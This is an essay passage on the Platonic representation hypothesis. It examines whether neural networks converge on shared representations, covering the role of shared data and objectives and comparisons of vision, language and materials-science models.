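Agreement among networks is weaker evidence about the world when their training data share a source. Suppose a naturalist wants to know whether two mushrooms are closely related, and at first thinks it equally likely that they are or aren't. She trains several networks, each on a different field guide, and checks whether each one places the mushrooms close together. Each network has an 80 percent chance of doing so if the mushrooms are related and a 20 percent chance if they aren't. If the guides were written independently, each network that groups the mushrooms multiplies the odds that they are related by 80/20,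 or 4, so two such networks give odds of 16 to 1. If the guides were all copied from one older guide, every network gives the same answer, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many networks group the mushrooms.

Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the authors copied. The probability that two networks both group the mushrooms is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.72, if they are related, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.12, if they aren't. The odds are 6 to 1. The table gives the probability that the mushrooms are related when every network groups them:

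| Number of networks | Independent guides | Copied guides | Even chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 2 | 94 percent | 80 percent | 86 percent |
| 3 | 98 percent | 80 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 | over 99.99 percent | 80 percent | 82 percent |

In the last column, agreement among ten networks is weaker evidence that the mushrooms are related than agreement among two. Even if the mushrooms were related, ten independent networks would all group them together only about 11 percent of the time, so perfect agreement mostly suggests copying.

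A shared training method can have the same effect as a shared guide. If every network relied on cap colour, for example, they could all make the same mistake even with independent guides.

Philosophers have examined this problem most closely for climate models, which share many assumptions. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement among models on a hypothesis about future climate shows that the hypothesis is probably true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She concluded that the arguments she examined did not establish any of these for the models of the time, although the prospects were better in some other fields.

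Lloyd (2015) is more optimistic in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*. In her main example, climate models that differ in other ways all include the effect of greenhouse gases and reproduce twentieth-century warming. She argues that this can support the role of greenhouse gases if there is independent evidence for the models' other assumptions. Applied to neural networks, her argument would require researchers to vary everything except the world the networks learn about. Most of the networks that Huh and colleagues compared share much else, including the transformer design and data from the web.

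Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement between models is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the competing hypotheses exclude one another, so the problem lies in the hypotheses rather than the models. The explanations for similar networks don't exclude one another. Two networks can match for all three reasons at once, because they learned about the same world, from the same web pages, by the same method. Researchers can learn more by changing one of these factors at a time.

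### Changing the objective

Training objectives differ most among vision models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 of them. Thirty were supervised, meaning they learned to predict labels such as "dog". Twenty were self-supervised and learned from images alone, for example by matching two views of the same picture. The other fourteen learned to match images with text.

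Ciernik and colleagues tested whether the similarity between networks depends on the test images. They computed the CKA of every pair of networks on 23 image collections, including flowers, aircraft, satellite pictures and medical images. They checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one collection were also most similar on another. The correlation between two collections averaged 0.76, so the ranking of pairs was fairly stable but far from fixed. Some of this stability may come from the measure, because CKA tends to give wide networks higher scores on every collection.

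The training objective affected the stability of the comparisons more than the networks' design or size did. Comparisons between self-supervised networks were the most stable, and comparisons between a supervised and an image-text network were the least. The image-text networks, rather than the self-supervised ones, were the most similar to one another, which fits the pluralist expectation that networks with the same task should cluster.

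However, the networks' objectives were closely tied to their training data. None of the image-text networks had trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and all the networks trained on its larger version were supervised. Ciernik and colleagues therefore also compared four network designs with the same kind of objective, each in two versions, one trained on ImageNet's thousand categories and one on photographs of places. Similarities were more stable among the networks trained on places than among those trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves less room for different solutions, so the networks may have converged on a specialized representation instead of a general one. The evidence is weak because four designs give only six pairs for each training set, but it goes against the expectation that more varied data bring networks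 closer together.

Their results also qualify the claim that successful networks are alike. On collections with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, networks with similar accuracy also had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues think ImageNet's varied photographs allow more ways to succeed. For example, a network can recognize a boat by its hull or by the water around it.

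### Changing the images

Training the same network on very different images can separate the effects of data from those of training. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter version, each on 10 million images. One copy was trained on ordinary photographs, such as Instagram posts and street views, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. All three had the same design, objective and length of training.

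Raugel and colleagues compared the networks with human brains. Eight people had their brains scanned while they looked at photographs of everyday scenes, and four others looked at photographs of objects while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activations, and tested it on new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

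Training raised the score whether a network saw only ordinary photographs, only satellite images or only images of cells. But the network trained on ordinary photographs scored highest in most of the brain regions that Raugel and colleagues examined, including the first visual area of the cortex. They say satellite and cell images are enough for a partial match with early visual areas because they share simple statistical patterns with everyday scenes.

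Shared subject matter can't easily explain the improvement from satellite and cell images, since microscope images contain no faces or chairs. The improvement could come from patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as edges and textures, which would support the convergence view for simple features. It could also come from the DINOv3 training method, which all three networks shared. The advantage of ordinary photographs supports the pluralists, but the test may exaggerate it. All the test pictures showed everyday scenes or objects, which two of the networks had not been trained on. Nobody measured how well the networks match one another on images of cells.

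Size had a consistent but small effect. When Raugel and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs, the average score rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterward, and it reached half its final score about 2 percent of the way through training. The linear formula can stretch or ignore directions of the representation, so a high score doesn't mean that the kernels match.

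Even untrained networks have partly similar representations. van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, discusses an experiment in which Chen and Bonner measured how well other networks and brain scans predict each direction of a network's representation. The directions that many networks shared also tended to resemble brain activity. This was true to a lesser degree in untrained networks, whose weights were random. The design of the networks must contribute to that resemblance, and so must the test pictures, because two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any network.

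Van Bree offers two explanations for the further resemblance that training produces. Networks may reproduce the statistics of their datasets, or the task may allow only a few efficient solutions. He finds the second more exciting because brains didn't learn from a collection like ImageNet. But people took the photographs in ImageNet, often of things people look at, so the training images overlap considerably with what people see.

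Comparing languages tests whether representations match when the training texts do not overlap. Researchers can train word vectors separately on English and Spanish texts, then use their geometry to match words with their translations, without a dictionary. In 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that this works much worse when the two collections of text come from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when the two sets of vectors come from different training algorithms. A shared world was therefore not enough for a good match, which also depended on what the texts were about and how the researchers trained the vectors. Word vectors are much simpler than current language models, which may be less sensitive to these differences.

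### Changing how much two inputs share

Researchers can't set exactly how much information a photograph and its caption share. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, therefore used artificial data with two kinds of input. They varied how much information the inputs shared, how much appeared in only one, and how strongly a transformation disguised the shared information in one of them.

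The networks' maximum similarity fell as the amount of unshared information rose. When there was little unshared information, adding layers to the network that received the disguised input made the networks much more similar, which suggests that this network needed the extra layers to undo the disguise. With more unshared information, extra layers made much less difference. Huh and colleagues' capacity argument is that larger networks come closer to a common optimum. The results support this argument only where the inputs contain mostly the same information.

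Unshared information limits how similar two networks' representations can be. Suppose a photograph and a caption each convey ten independent facts about a scene, with eight in common. If each network represents its ten facts in separate directions with equal weight, their CKA is 8/10, or 0.8. If only two facts are shared, it is 0.2. Larger networks can't raise these scores unless they discard some of the facts that the other network doesn't receive. Balestriero and LeCun encouraged this in their text networks by pairing different captions of the same photograph.

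Networks might also become similar because a shared representation makes each of them better at its own task. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) describes a direct test, in which an extra term in the training objective makes two networks' representations more similar. On artificial data where the two networks' inputs had a lot of information in common, strengthening this term made each network better at classifying its own inputs, until the gains levelled off. On real data, too, the benefit depended on shared information. Because the researchers imposed the similarity, the experiment shows only that it can be useful, not why it arises without such a term.

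### What fitting the same data guarantees

Mathematicians call a representation identifiable if any two models that fit the data equally well must have the same representation, apart from some specified kind of change. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved such a result in 2021 for a large class of networks, which includes many classifiers and language models. These networks compute the probability of a label $y$ (or a next word fragment) for an input $x$ from the inner product of two vectors:

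$$\log P(y\mid x)=\langle f(x),g(y)\rangle-\log Z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the input, $g(y)$ is a vector for the label, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a second network, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. If we subtract the equation for a reference label $y_0$ from the one for $y$, the term $Z(x)$ disappears, and the two networks must satisfy

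$$\langle f(x),\,g(y)-g(y_0)\rangle=\langle f'(x),\,g'(y)-g'(y_0)\rangle .$$

If $f(x)$ has 100 coordinates, we can choose 100 labels and get 100 such equations for each input. If the labels are varied enough that none of the 100 difference vectors is a linear combination of the others in either network, we can solve the equations to get $f(x)=Af'(x)$, where the matrix $A$ is the same for every input. The two representations are then the same up to a reversible linear transformation.

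This theorem makes precise how shared data can produce shared representations, but it doesn't guarantee a high similarity score, because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose a network places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second. If another network shrinks the vertical axis to a quarter of its length, the third input moves to (0, 0.5) and becomes the first input's nearest neighbour. The two networks can still make identical predictions if the label vectors compensate.

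The theorem also assumes that the predictions match exactly. If one network gives a label a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.000001, their predictions are almost the same in practice, but the logarithms in the equation differ by 4.6. The theorem applies to networks that predict the same labels from the same inputs. A vision model and a language model have different inputs and predict different things, so the theorem can't explain why their representations match.

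### How training chooses a solution

Because a linear transformation of a network's representation can leave its predictions unchanged, something other than the data must determine how much the network stretches each direction. Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $E$ to get the representation, then multiplies the representation by a second matrix $W$ to get the reconstruction $WEx$. If two training runs differ only in that one doubles a coordinate of the representation and halves the corresponding column of $W$, they produce the same reconstruction.

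The simplest version has one number in each table, $e$ and $w$, and reconstructs its input perfectly when $ew=1$. If training takes extremely small steps, the difference $e^2-w^2$ never changes. A run that starts with a difference of 3.75 ends at $e=2$ and $w=0.5$, and a run that starts at −3.75 ends at $e=0.5$ and $w=2$. More data won't make the two runs agree, because both already reconstruct every input. With several coordinates, each direction has its own scale factor, so the kernels of two runs differ in shape as well as scale.

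Developers can remove this freedom with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Among the solutions with $ew=1$, the penalty $e^2+w^2$ is smallest when both numbers are 1, so every run ends at the same stretch. Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on pairs of runs. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs met their criteria for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs did with unlimited data. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably on all three measures once they had at least 4,096 examples.

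The two runs in each pair learned about the same world from the same kind of data, with the same objective, but ended up with different kernels. A shared world and shared data are therefore not enough to make kernels match. Ziyin and Chuang's proof about linear networks supports this conclusion, since there too the training method determines which solution the networks share.

Shi and colleagues also trained image classifiers, where several of their predictions failed. They expected that classifiers trained without weight decay would not agree reliably on neighbours, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. They also expected small starting weights to work almost as well as weight decay, but these fell short with a standard training method. With weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on distances as well as neighbours, as predicted. In real classifiers, then, the choice of training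 method seems to affect exact distances more than neighbourhoods.

### Two objectives that learn the same relation

A second theorem concerns two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. Both train a network to recognize which observations occur together. In an idealized setting, a network trained with InfoNCE learns the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, as in the PMI derivation of Huh and colleagues, while a network trained with the spectral contrastive loss learns the ratio itself.

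In the example of the beach, waves have a ratio of 2 with other waves, 1.5 with sand and 0.25 with snow. The base-2 logarithms are 1, 0.58 and −2. Both networks place sand closer to waves than snow is, but by different amounts. The drop in similarity from sand to snow is 2.5 times the drop from waves to sand for the spectral network, which uses the ratios, and about six times for the other, which uses the logarithms. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two such networks converge on the same ordering of all distances as their data increase, while their CKA stays below 1.

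Their simulation confirmed this, but only with a very large amount of data. For each of 96 pairs, they compared the order of the distances among eight test inputs. No pair agreed on the whole order with up to about 270 million examples, but 94 did with about 17 billion.

Trained image networks didn't follow this pattern. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even about neighbours, by the standard Shi and colleagues had set. Shi and colleagues also looked for an increasing curve that would turn one network's distances into the other's. The best curve removed only about 15 percent of the difference that remained after fitting a straight line. The objective therefore seems to change which inputs are close together, as well as how the network measures distance. The networks may also have had too little data or not reached the best solution for their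 objectives, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. However, it is consistent with Ciernik and colleagues' finding that the objective matters in practice.

### A shared list of attributes

Bangachev and colleagues, who think that networks converge on the attributes of objects, propose a model in which all three causes have a place. In this model, a network's representation of an object $X$ is approximately

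$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X))+\eta .$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. $M(X)$ gives the weight of each attribute, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The table $A$ assigns a direction to each attribute, and $\eta$ is an error. The weights, directions and errors can differ between networks because of their data, objective and design.

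Suppose a network represents a fire engine by the attributes "vehicle", "emergency" and "red", an ambulance by "vehicle", "emergency" and "white", and a strawberry by "fruit", "small" and "red". If the attributes have equal weight and perpendicular directions, and each object's vector has length one, the inner product of two objects' vectors is the share of attributes they have in common. It is 2/3 for the fire engine and the ambulance, and 1/3 for the fire engine and the strawberry. Each object therefore has the same nearest neighbours in any two networks that represent these attributes this way.

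Bangachev and colleagues prove that networks will largely agree on which objects are close together if the errors are small, the directions are nearly separate and the weights are within fixed limits. The exact distances can still differ between networks, which would explain why neighbourhoods match better than the overall geometry.

The limits on the weights matter a great deal. If a network's objective depends mostly on colour, colour might account for 80 percent of the squared length of each vector and the other two attributes for 10 percent each. The fire engine's inner product is then 0.2 with the ambulance and 0.8 with the strawberry, so its nearest neighbour changes. Both networks encode the same attributes, but their objectives determine which attributes count most.

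Some differences between networks are easier to remove. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each network's average vector and rescaling the results consistently made networks more similar. Networks are less similar on rare words, and the error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as one would expect if it were random. On this estimate, a word a hundred times more common has a tenth of the error.

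The proposal fits these findings, but it doesn't show that the world causes the match. It assumes that every object has one list of attributes that all networks share. A pluralist will question whether there is a single list, since a cook and a botanist would describe a strawberry differently. Word frequency also depends on how people use language, so its effect is compatible with both a shared world and shared human data.

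### Separating the world from its records

The world affects networks only through data, so "shared world" and "shared data" can describe two stages of the same process. People record some events, and networks learn from the records. If waves usually occurred next to snow, photographs, texts and the networks trained on them would all be different.

The two sides dispute which part of this process produces the match. Tourists mostly photograph the Eiffel Tower in good weather, and travel writers mostly describe it in good weather. A vision model and a language model could therefore both associate the tower with blue sky, even though Paris is often cloudy. That match would come from similar habits in how people photograph and describe the tower. Both models could also associate the tower with the river beside it, and a satellite image or a surveyor's map would confirm that the river is there.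 Stakenborg's argument about the human internet is strongest for matches like the blue sky.

In principle, researchers could separate the two by varying what happens and how people record it:

| | Similar recording habits | Different recording habits |
|---|---|---|
| Same events | Photographs and captions from the web | Street photographs and radar scans of the same city |
| Different events | Photographs and captions from two simulated worlds with different rules | Street photographs and microscope images of cells |

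If the events are the main cause, similarity should remain high when only the recording habits change and fall when only the events change. If the habits are the main cause, the reverse should happen. Researchers would also have to repeat each comparison with different objectives and designs, since a shared training method could produce high similarity in all four cases.

Most comparisons of vision and language models belong in the top left, where both explanations predict a match. Raugel and colleagues changed both the events and the instruments when they moved from street views to images of cells. Søgaard and colleagues likewise changed both subject and style when they moved from parliamentary debates to medical documents. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues controlled what their inputs had in common, but their artificial data don't contain human habits of recording. These experiments show that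 data and training affect similarity, but they neither isolate the contribution of a shared world nor rule it out.

Researchers can never fully separate the influence of the world from that of the data, because recording habits also depend on the world. People photograph the Eiffel Tower in sunshine partly because sunlight makes clearer pictures. Any data used to train a network also has to be selected by an instrument or a person. But researchers can vary the instruments and the selection, as Wimsatt recommended for measurement in general. If networks trained on photographs, radar and sound all represented the same streets as similar, it would be hard to attribute the match to photographers' habits.

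## Do models trained for different sciences converge?

Many models built for chemistry, materials science and biology learn from calculated energies or protein sequences rather than web photographs and captions, so people's choices about what to photograph and describe can't explain why the models' representations match. These models also serve fields with different aims, and pluralists expect such models to cluster by field.

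### What the models take in and predict

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, often in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms in a different order, so its string is COC. Neural networks trained on these strings learn much as language models do, by predicting missing or later characters.

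Other networks take in the element and three-dimensional position of every atom. Most of these are machine-learning interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. If $E$ is the energy and $\mathbf r_i$ the position of atom $i$, the force on the atom is

$$\mathbf F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf r_i},$$

which pushes the atom in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. "Conservative" potentials compute the forces from the energy in this way, while "direct" ones predict them separately. Researchers use potentials to simulate how atoms move, because a quantum-mechanical calculation of every step would take far longer. The potentials learn from a large store of such calculations.

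Rotating a crystal doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Some models, called equivariant, are designed so that their predictions always follow this rule, while others have to learn it from examples.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Sequence models take in the chain as a string of letters, and most learn to fill in hidden letters. Structure models take in the folded shape, and some learn to predict a sequence that would fold into it.

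### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, including all these kinds and general language models. Many of the models are closely related. For example, three language models account for nine of the entries because each appears with three combinations of instructions and input format.

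The test inputs came from five collections: small organic molecules (QM9), larger and more varied molecules (OMol25), two sets of inorganic materials (OMat24 and sAlex), and proteins from the Protein Data Bank. Edamadaka and colleagues ran up to 50,000 structures from a collection through each model and recorded the last layer before the output. Where a model produces one vector per atom, they averaged the vectors over the whole structure. They then used four measures:

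| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| CKNNA | The two kernels, as in CKA, but only for pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models |
| Distance correlation | The distances between all pairs of inputs |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many variables one needs to describe each model's vectors |
| Information imbalance | How close one model places inputs that are nearest neighbours in the other |

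Most of the results use CKNNA with 25 neighbours. On QM9, string models and coordinate models had similar neighbourhoods, and their scores were higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. The molecules in QM9 are small and close to their lowest-energy shape, so a string nearly determines the positions of the atoms even though it doesn't record them. Both kinds of model therefore receive almost the same information.

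Huh and colleagues' argument assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations, so it should work here. But a large, flexible molecule can take many shapes with different energies while its string stays the same, so a string model couldn't distinguish those shapes.

General language models that received SMILES strings matched the potentials about as well as specialized string models did. But when one of them, Qwen3, received lists of coordinates instead, its representations were close to noise. The lists contained everything a potential uses, so the format mattered more than the information for this model.

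Protein sequence models and protein structure models matched even better, with scores nearly twice those of the best pairs of string and coordinate models on small molecules.

Most of the scientific models also had similar intrinsic dimensions on each dataset, at about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence, but it is weak evidence because unrelated representations can have the same dimension. A map of Europe and a chart of people's heights and weights, for example, are both two-dimensional.

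### Do more accurate models become more alike?

Edamadaka and colleagues used 1,000 materials from OMat24 to test for convergence. They compared each model's error in predicting energy with its similarity to the most accurate model, UMA Medium, which Meta trained on five large datasets. Models with smaller errors were more similar to UMA Medium.

The models had learned from calculations with different zero points for energy, so Edamadaka and colleagues corrected the comparison by subtracting whatever a simple formula could predict based on the number of atoms of each element. The remainder mostly reflects how the atoms are arranged.

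UMA and many of the other models trained on OMat24, the source of the test materials. Even if accuracy itself made no difference, those models should have smaller errors on these materials and should also resemble UMA more because of the shared data. Models trained only on MPtrj, an older and smaller set of materials, would have larger errors and resemble UMA less. The trend across all the models therefore can't show whether accuracy or shared training data accounts for the resemblance.

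A fairer test compares models trained on the same data. Edamadaka and colleagues report that, within the EquiformerV2 family, such models also came closer to UMA as they grew larger and more accurate. This supports convergence, though the family has at most three sizes for each set of training data.

They found a similar trend on QM9, where they used distance correlation and an Orb-v3 model was the most accurate. But MACE-OFF, a potential trained on organic molecules, predicted the energies of QM9 molecules well even though its representations were quite different from those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that it occupies a local optimum, a solution that works for one kind of molecule but doesn't generalize to others. In support, they note that Orb-v3 does much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemical benchmark.

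They may be right about MACE-OFF, but the same reply could be made about any accurate model that fails to match the others, which makes convergence hard to refute. A pluralist would add that MACE-OFF does well at the task its developers chose.

### Training data matter more than architecture

Edamadaka and colleagues also converted the similarity scores into distances and drew a family tree of the models, using a method that biologists apply to species. The models grouped first by training data, then by how they handle rotation, and then by architecture. MACE-OFF was far from MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but was trained on inorganic materials. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj.

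Pluralists predict this clustering. But the two MACE models differ both in subject matter and in the approximations their developers used in the underlying calculations. The tree shows that the data as a whole matter, but not which aspect of the data is responsible for the clustering.

The information imbalance results support the same conclusion. On QM9, models trained on the same dataset almost always contained the same information, while models trained on different datasets often contained unrelated information. Yet Edamadaka and colleagues summarize their work as showing that models trained on different datasets have highly similar representations of small molecules. That summary is consistent with these results only if "highly similar" means well above chance and still allows large differences.

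### When all the models fail alike

Most of the potentials in the study had trained on materials. To see what happens with unfamiliar inputs, Edamadaka and colleagues gave them molecules from OMol25, and relied mainly on information imbalance to compare the results. For each input, one takes the nearest neighbour in model A and finds its rank among the neighbours in model B. With $N$ inputs, the imbalance is

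$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in }B).$$

If B has the same nearest neighbours as A, every rank is 1 and the imbalance is close to 0. If the two models are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A. For example, a model that encodes both the composition and the shape of molecules can predict the neighbours of a model that encodes only composition, but not the other way round.

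On familiar materials, the representations of weak models had almost no information in common. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations also grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations had collapsed and lacked features needed to describe large, complex molecules.

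Ethanol and dimethyl ether illustrate how such a collapse produces agreement. Suppose several models represent only which atoms a molecule contains. All of them place the two substances at the same point, since both molecules have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The models agree perfectly about every molecule because they all leave out how the atoms are bonded. As a result, none of them can predict that ethanol is lower in energy by about 50 kilojoules per mole, or that it is a liquid at room temperature while dimethyl ether is a gas.

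Huh and colleagues found that strong vision models were alike and weak ones differed. The scientific models showed the same pattern on familiar materials but the opposite pattern on unfamiliar molecules. A high similarity score is therefore a sign of a good representation only if the models also predict well, so Ramidi and Scharp were right to distinguish growing similarity from growing accuracy.

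The collapse affected the broad layout more than the immediate neighbourhoods. Distance correlation was higher for the unfamiliar molecules, while CKNNA was higher for the familiar materials.

The result also shows how much a representation depends on its target domain. The same laws of quantum mechanics govern crystals and organic molecules, but training on crystals did not give these models a good representation of molecules.

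### Comparing atoms instead of structures

In *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, Li and Walsh (2025) examined seven potentials, including several versions of MACE and two of Orb-v3. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the work, as Kakar reports in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*. Li and Walsh also conclude that the models share one geometry, but their results for neighbours look very different from those of Edamadaka and colleagues.

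They compared about 283,000 individual atoms from 27,000 structures. To give all the models the same coordinates, they chose 100 reference atoms, or anchors, and replaced each atom's vector $\mathbf e_i$ with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors:

$$\mathbf z_i=\big(\cos(\mathbf e_i,\mathbf a_1),\dots,\cos(\mathbf e_i,\mathbf a_{100})\big).$$

Each model has its own vectors for the anchors, but the anchors are the same 100 atoms, so the lists have matching entries.

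After this step, all seven models arranged the elements roughly as the periodic table does, with the halogens together, for example. A model with random weights showed no chemical pattern, so training must have contributed to the arrangement. The MACE models trained on MPtrj scored above 0.86 out of 1 with one another for similarity of overall layout. Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and close to zero between Orb-v3 and the equivariant models. The models therefore shared their broad layout more than their neighbourhoods, which is almost the reverse of the Aristotelian hypothesis.

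Edamadaka and colleagues, by contrast, found that the conservative versions of Orb-v3 were strongly similar to MACE and EquiformerV2, which are equivariant. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Li and Walsh divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms on the two lists combined, which gives lower scores than mKNN. A score of 0.38 on their scale means about 55 percent of each list is shared. They also found that the conversion to anchors itself lowered the overlap considerably.

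It probably also matters whether the models are compared on atoms or on whole structures. When Li and Walsh rotated a crystal of barium cerium oxide, the vectors from the equivariant models stayed the same and those from the Orb-v3 models changed. Many atoms in a crystal have surroundings that differ only in orientation, and MACE gives such atoms the same vector while Orb-v3 gives them different ones.

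Suppose that MACE places two such atoms at (1, 0), while Orb-v3 places one at (1, 0.5) and the other at (1, −0.5). The average is (1, 0) in both models. A comparison of whole structures, like the one by Edamadaka and colleagues, would therefore show no difference, but a comparison of individual atoms would show one. Someone searching a database for similar crystals needs the comparison of whole structures, while someone studying how one atom moves needs the comparison of atoms.

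The models also agreed less about fine distinctions. Li and Walsh took two crystal forms of titanium dioxide and computed the difference between their vectors in each model. If two models distinguished the forms in the same way, these differences would have a cosine similarity of 1. Between the largest MACE model and the others, the similarity ranged from 0.14 to 0.47, compared with 0.54 to 0.87 for a complex oxide taken as a whole.

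Li and Walsh describe the models as converging, but they compared seven finished models and did not establish that similarity rises with size or accuracy. Their results are evidence that the models are similar, while the evidence for convergence in materials science comes mainly from Edamadaka and colleagues.

### How much of one model can another recover?

Two models can arrange their inputs differently and still contain the same information. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested for shared information by trying to reconstruct one model's vectors from another's. For the global test, they fitted a single linear formula to all the atoms. For the local test, they fitted a separate formula around each atom, which allows for relationships that are not linear overall. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction,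 and an error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average.

| Models | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|
| Four potentials of different designs (average) | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Four MACE potentials with different training data (average) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Same design and structures: energy model used to reconstruct density-of-states model | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Same design and structures: density-of-states model used to reconstruct energy model | 0.56 | 0.28 |

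The square of an error is the share of the variation that the formula misses. Between potentials of different designs, a linear formula missed about 44 percent and the local formulas about 14 percent. Potentials of similar accuracy can therefore contain quite different information.

Chorna and colleagues explain that a potential's task does little to constrain its representation. A network could in principle store the energy in one coordinate and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the structure. The theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma doesn't rule this out, because it requires many varied labels, while a potential predicts a single energy, plus three force components per atom.

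The last two rows of the table come closest to testing whether a model's purpose shapes its representation. The two models have nearly the same design and trained on the same structures, but one predicts energies and forces, and the other predicts the density of states, which describes the energies available to electrons in a material. Their representations were about as hard to reconstruct from each other as those of potentials with different designs and datasets. This strongly supports the pluralist claim that a representation depends on its purpose, although different random starting points may account for part of the difference.

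Another comparison favours convergence. On organic structures, Chorna and colleagues could reconstruct MACE-OFF's vectors from MACE-MP's almost perfectly, with a global error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. MACE-MP, which was trained on a wider range of elements, contained nearly everything that the more specialised MACE-OFF did, even though the two were far apart on the family tree. As Huh and colleagues would expect, broader training had added to what the narrower model represented without replacing it.

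UMA, whose larger version served as the point of convergence for materials, combines several sets of weights in proportions that depend on which of its five datasets the input belongs to. When Chorna and colleagues gave a smaller version the same structures under different dataset settings, its vectors changed substantially, so it is less unified than the larger version's role suggests. Bosch and colleagues had predicted that a network covering many Umwelten would need some way to select what is relevant to each. But DPA-3.1, which uses one shared network with a separate output stage for each of 31 datasets, kept its representations much more consistent, so a model can cover several domains without such strong specialization.

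### Composition and common ancestry

Edamadaka and colleagues included a random baseline in their comparison but did not report calibrating their results by shuffling, so chance might account for some of the similarity.

Chance similarity can't explain much of the CKNNA results, because with 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, unrelated models would share only about 0.05 percent of their neighbours. Distance correlation, as Edamadaka and colleagues define it, has the same form as CKA, so a high effective dimension raises its chance level. If the effective dimension were 100 in both models, the chance level would be 0.002 with 50,000 structures but 0.1 with 1,000. The convergence test on QM9 used 1,000 molecules, so its trend most needs calibration.

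Calibrating against ordinary shuffling also doesn't remove similarity that has an uninteresting cause. Shi and colleagues argue that the baselines need to preserve such causes, and give caption length as an example from vision and language models. For materials, the obvious candidate is composition, since two models that only count the atoms of each element would agree far more than shuffled pairings do. A stricter baseline would shuffle materials only among those with the same elements in the same proportions, so any agreement above the baseline would have to come from how the atoms are arranged.

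Homology, the descent of proteins from common ancestors, can create the same problem. Human and horse haemoglobin share most of their sequence and fold into almost the same shape because both descend from the haemoglobin of a common ancestor. A sequence model can place them close together from their amino-acid sequences alone, and a structure model can do so from their shapes.

Suppose a test set consists of families of 26 closely related proteins. In both models, each protein's 25 nearest neighbours would then be the rest of its family, so the overlap would be perfect even if the models positioned the families differently relative to one another. Keeping one protein per family would remove this effect.

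Some of the protein models were also trained on both sequences and structures. ProstT5 and ESM3 were, and each appears twice in the comparison, once with sequences as input and once with structures. ProteinMPNN takes a structure as input but is trained to predict its sequence. The cleanest comparison would pair a model trained only on sequences with one trained only on structures.

Even so, proteins provide the most promising evidence of convergence across scientific practices. Biologists obtain sequences by reading DNA, and structures by methods such as scattering X-rays from crystals. If sequence models and structure models represented proteins similarly, even after researchers removed closely related proteins and kept the training data separate, shared recording habits would be a poor explanation because the instruments have so little in common.

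### What the simulations assume

Potentials don't have that advantage. Exact quantum-mechanical calculations are possible only for very small systems, so most of the training data for potentials come from density functional theory, which calculates energy from electron density. The exact form of one term in the theory is unknown, so researchers choose an approximation for it, called a functional. Most of the materials models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared learned from data calculated with the same functional, PBE.

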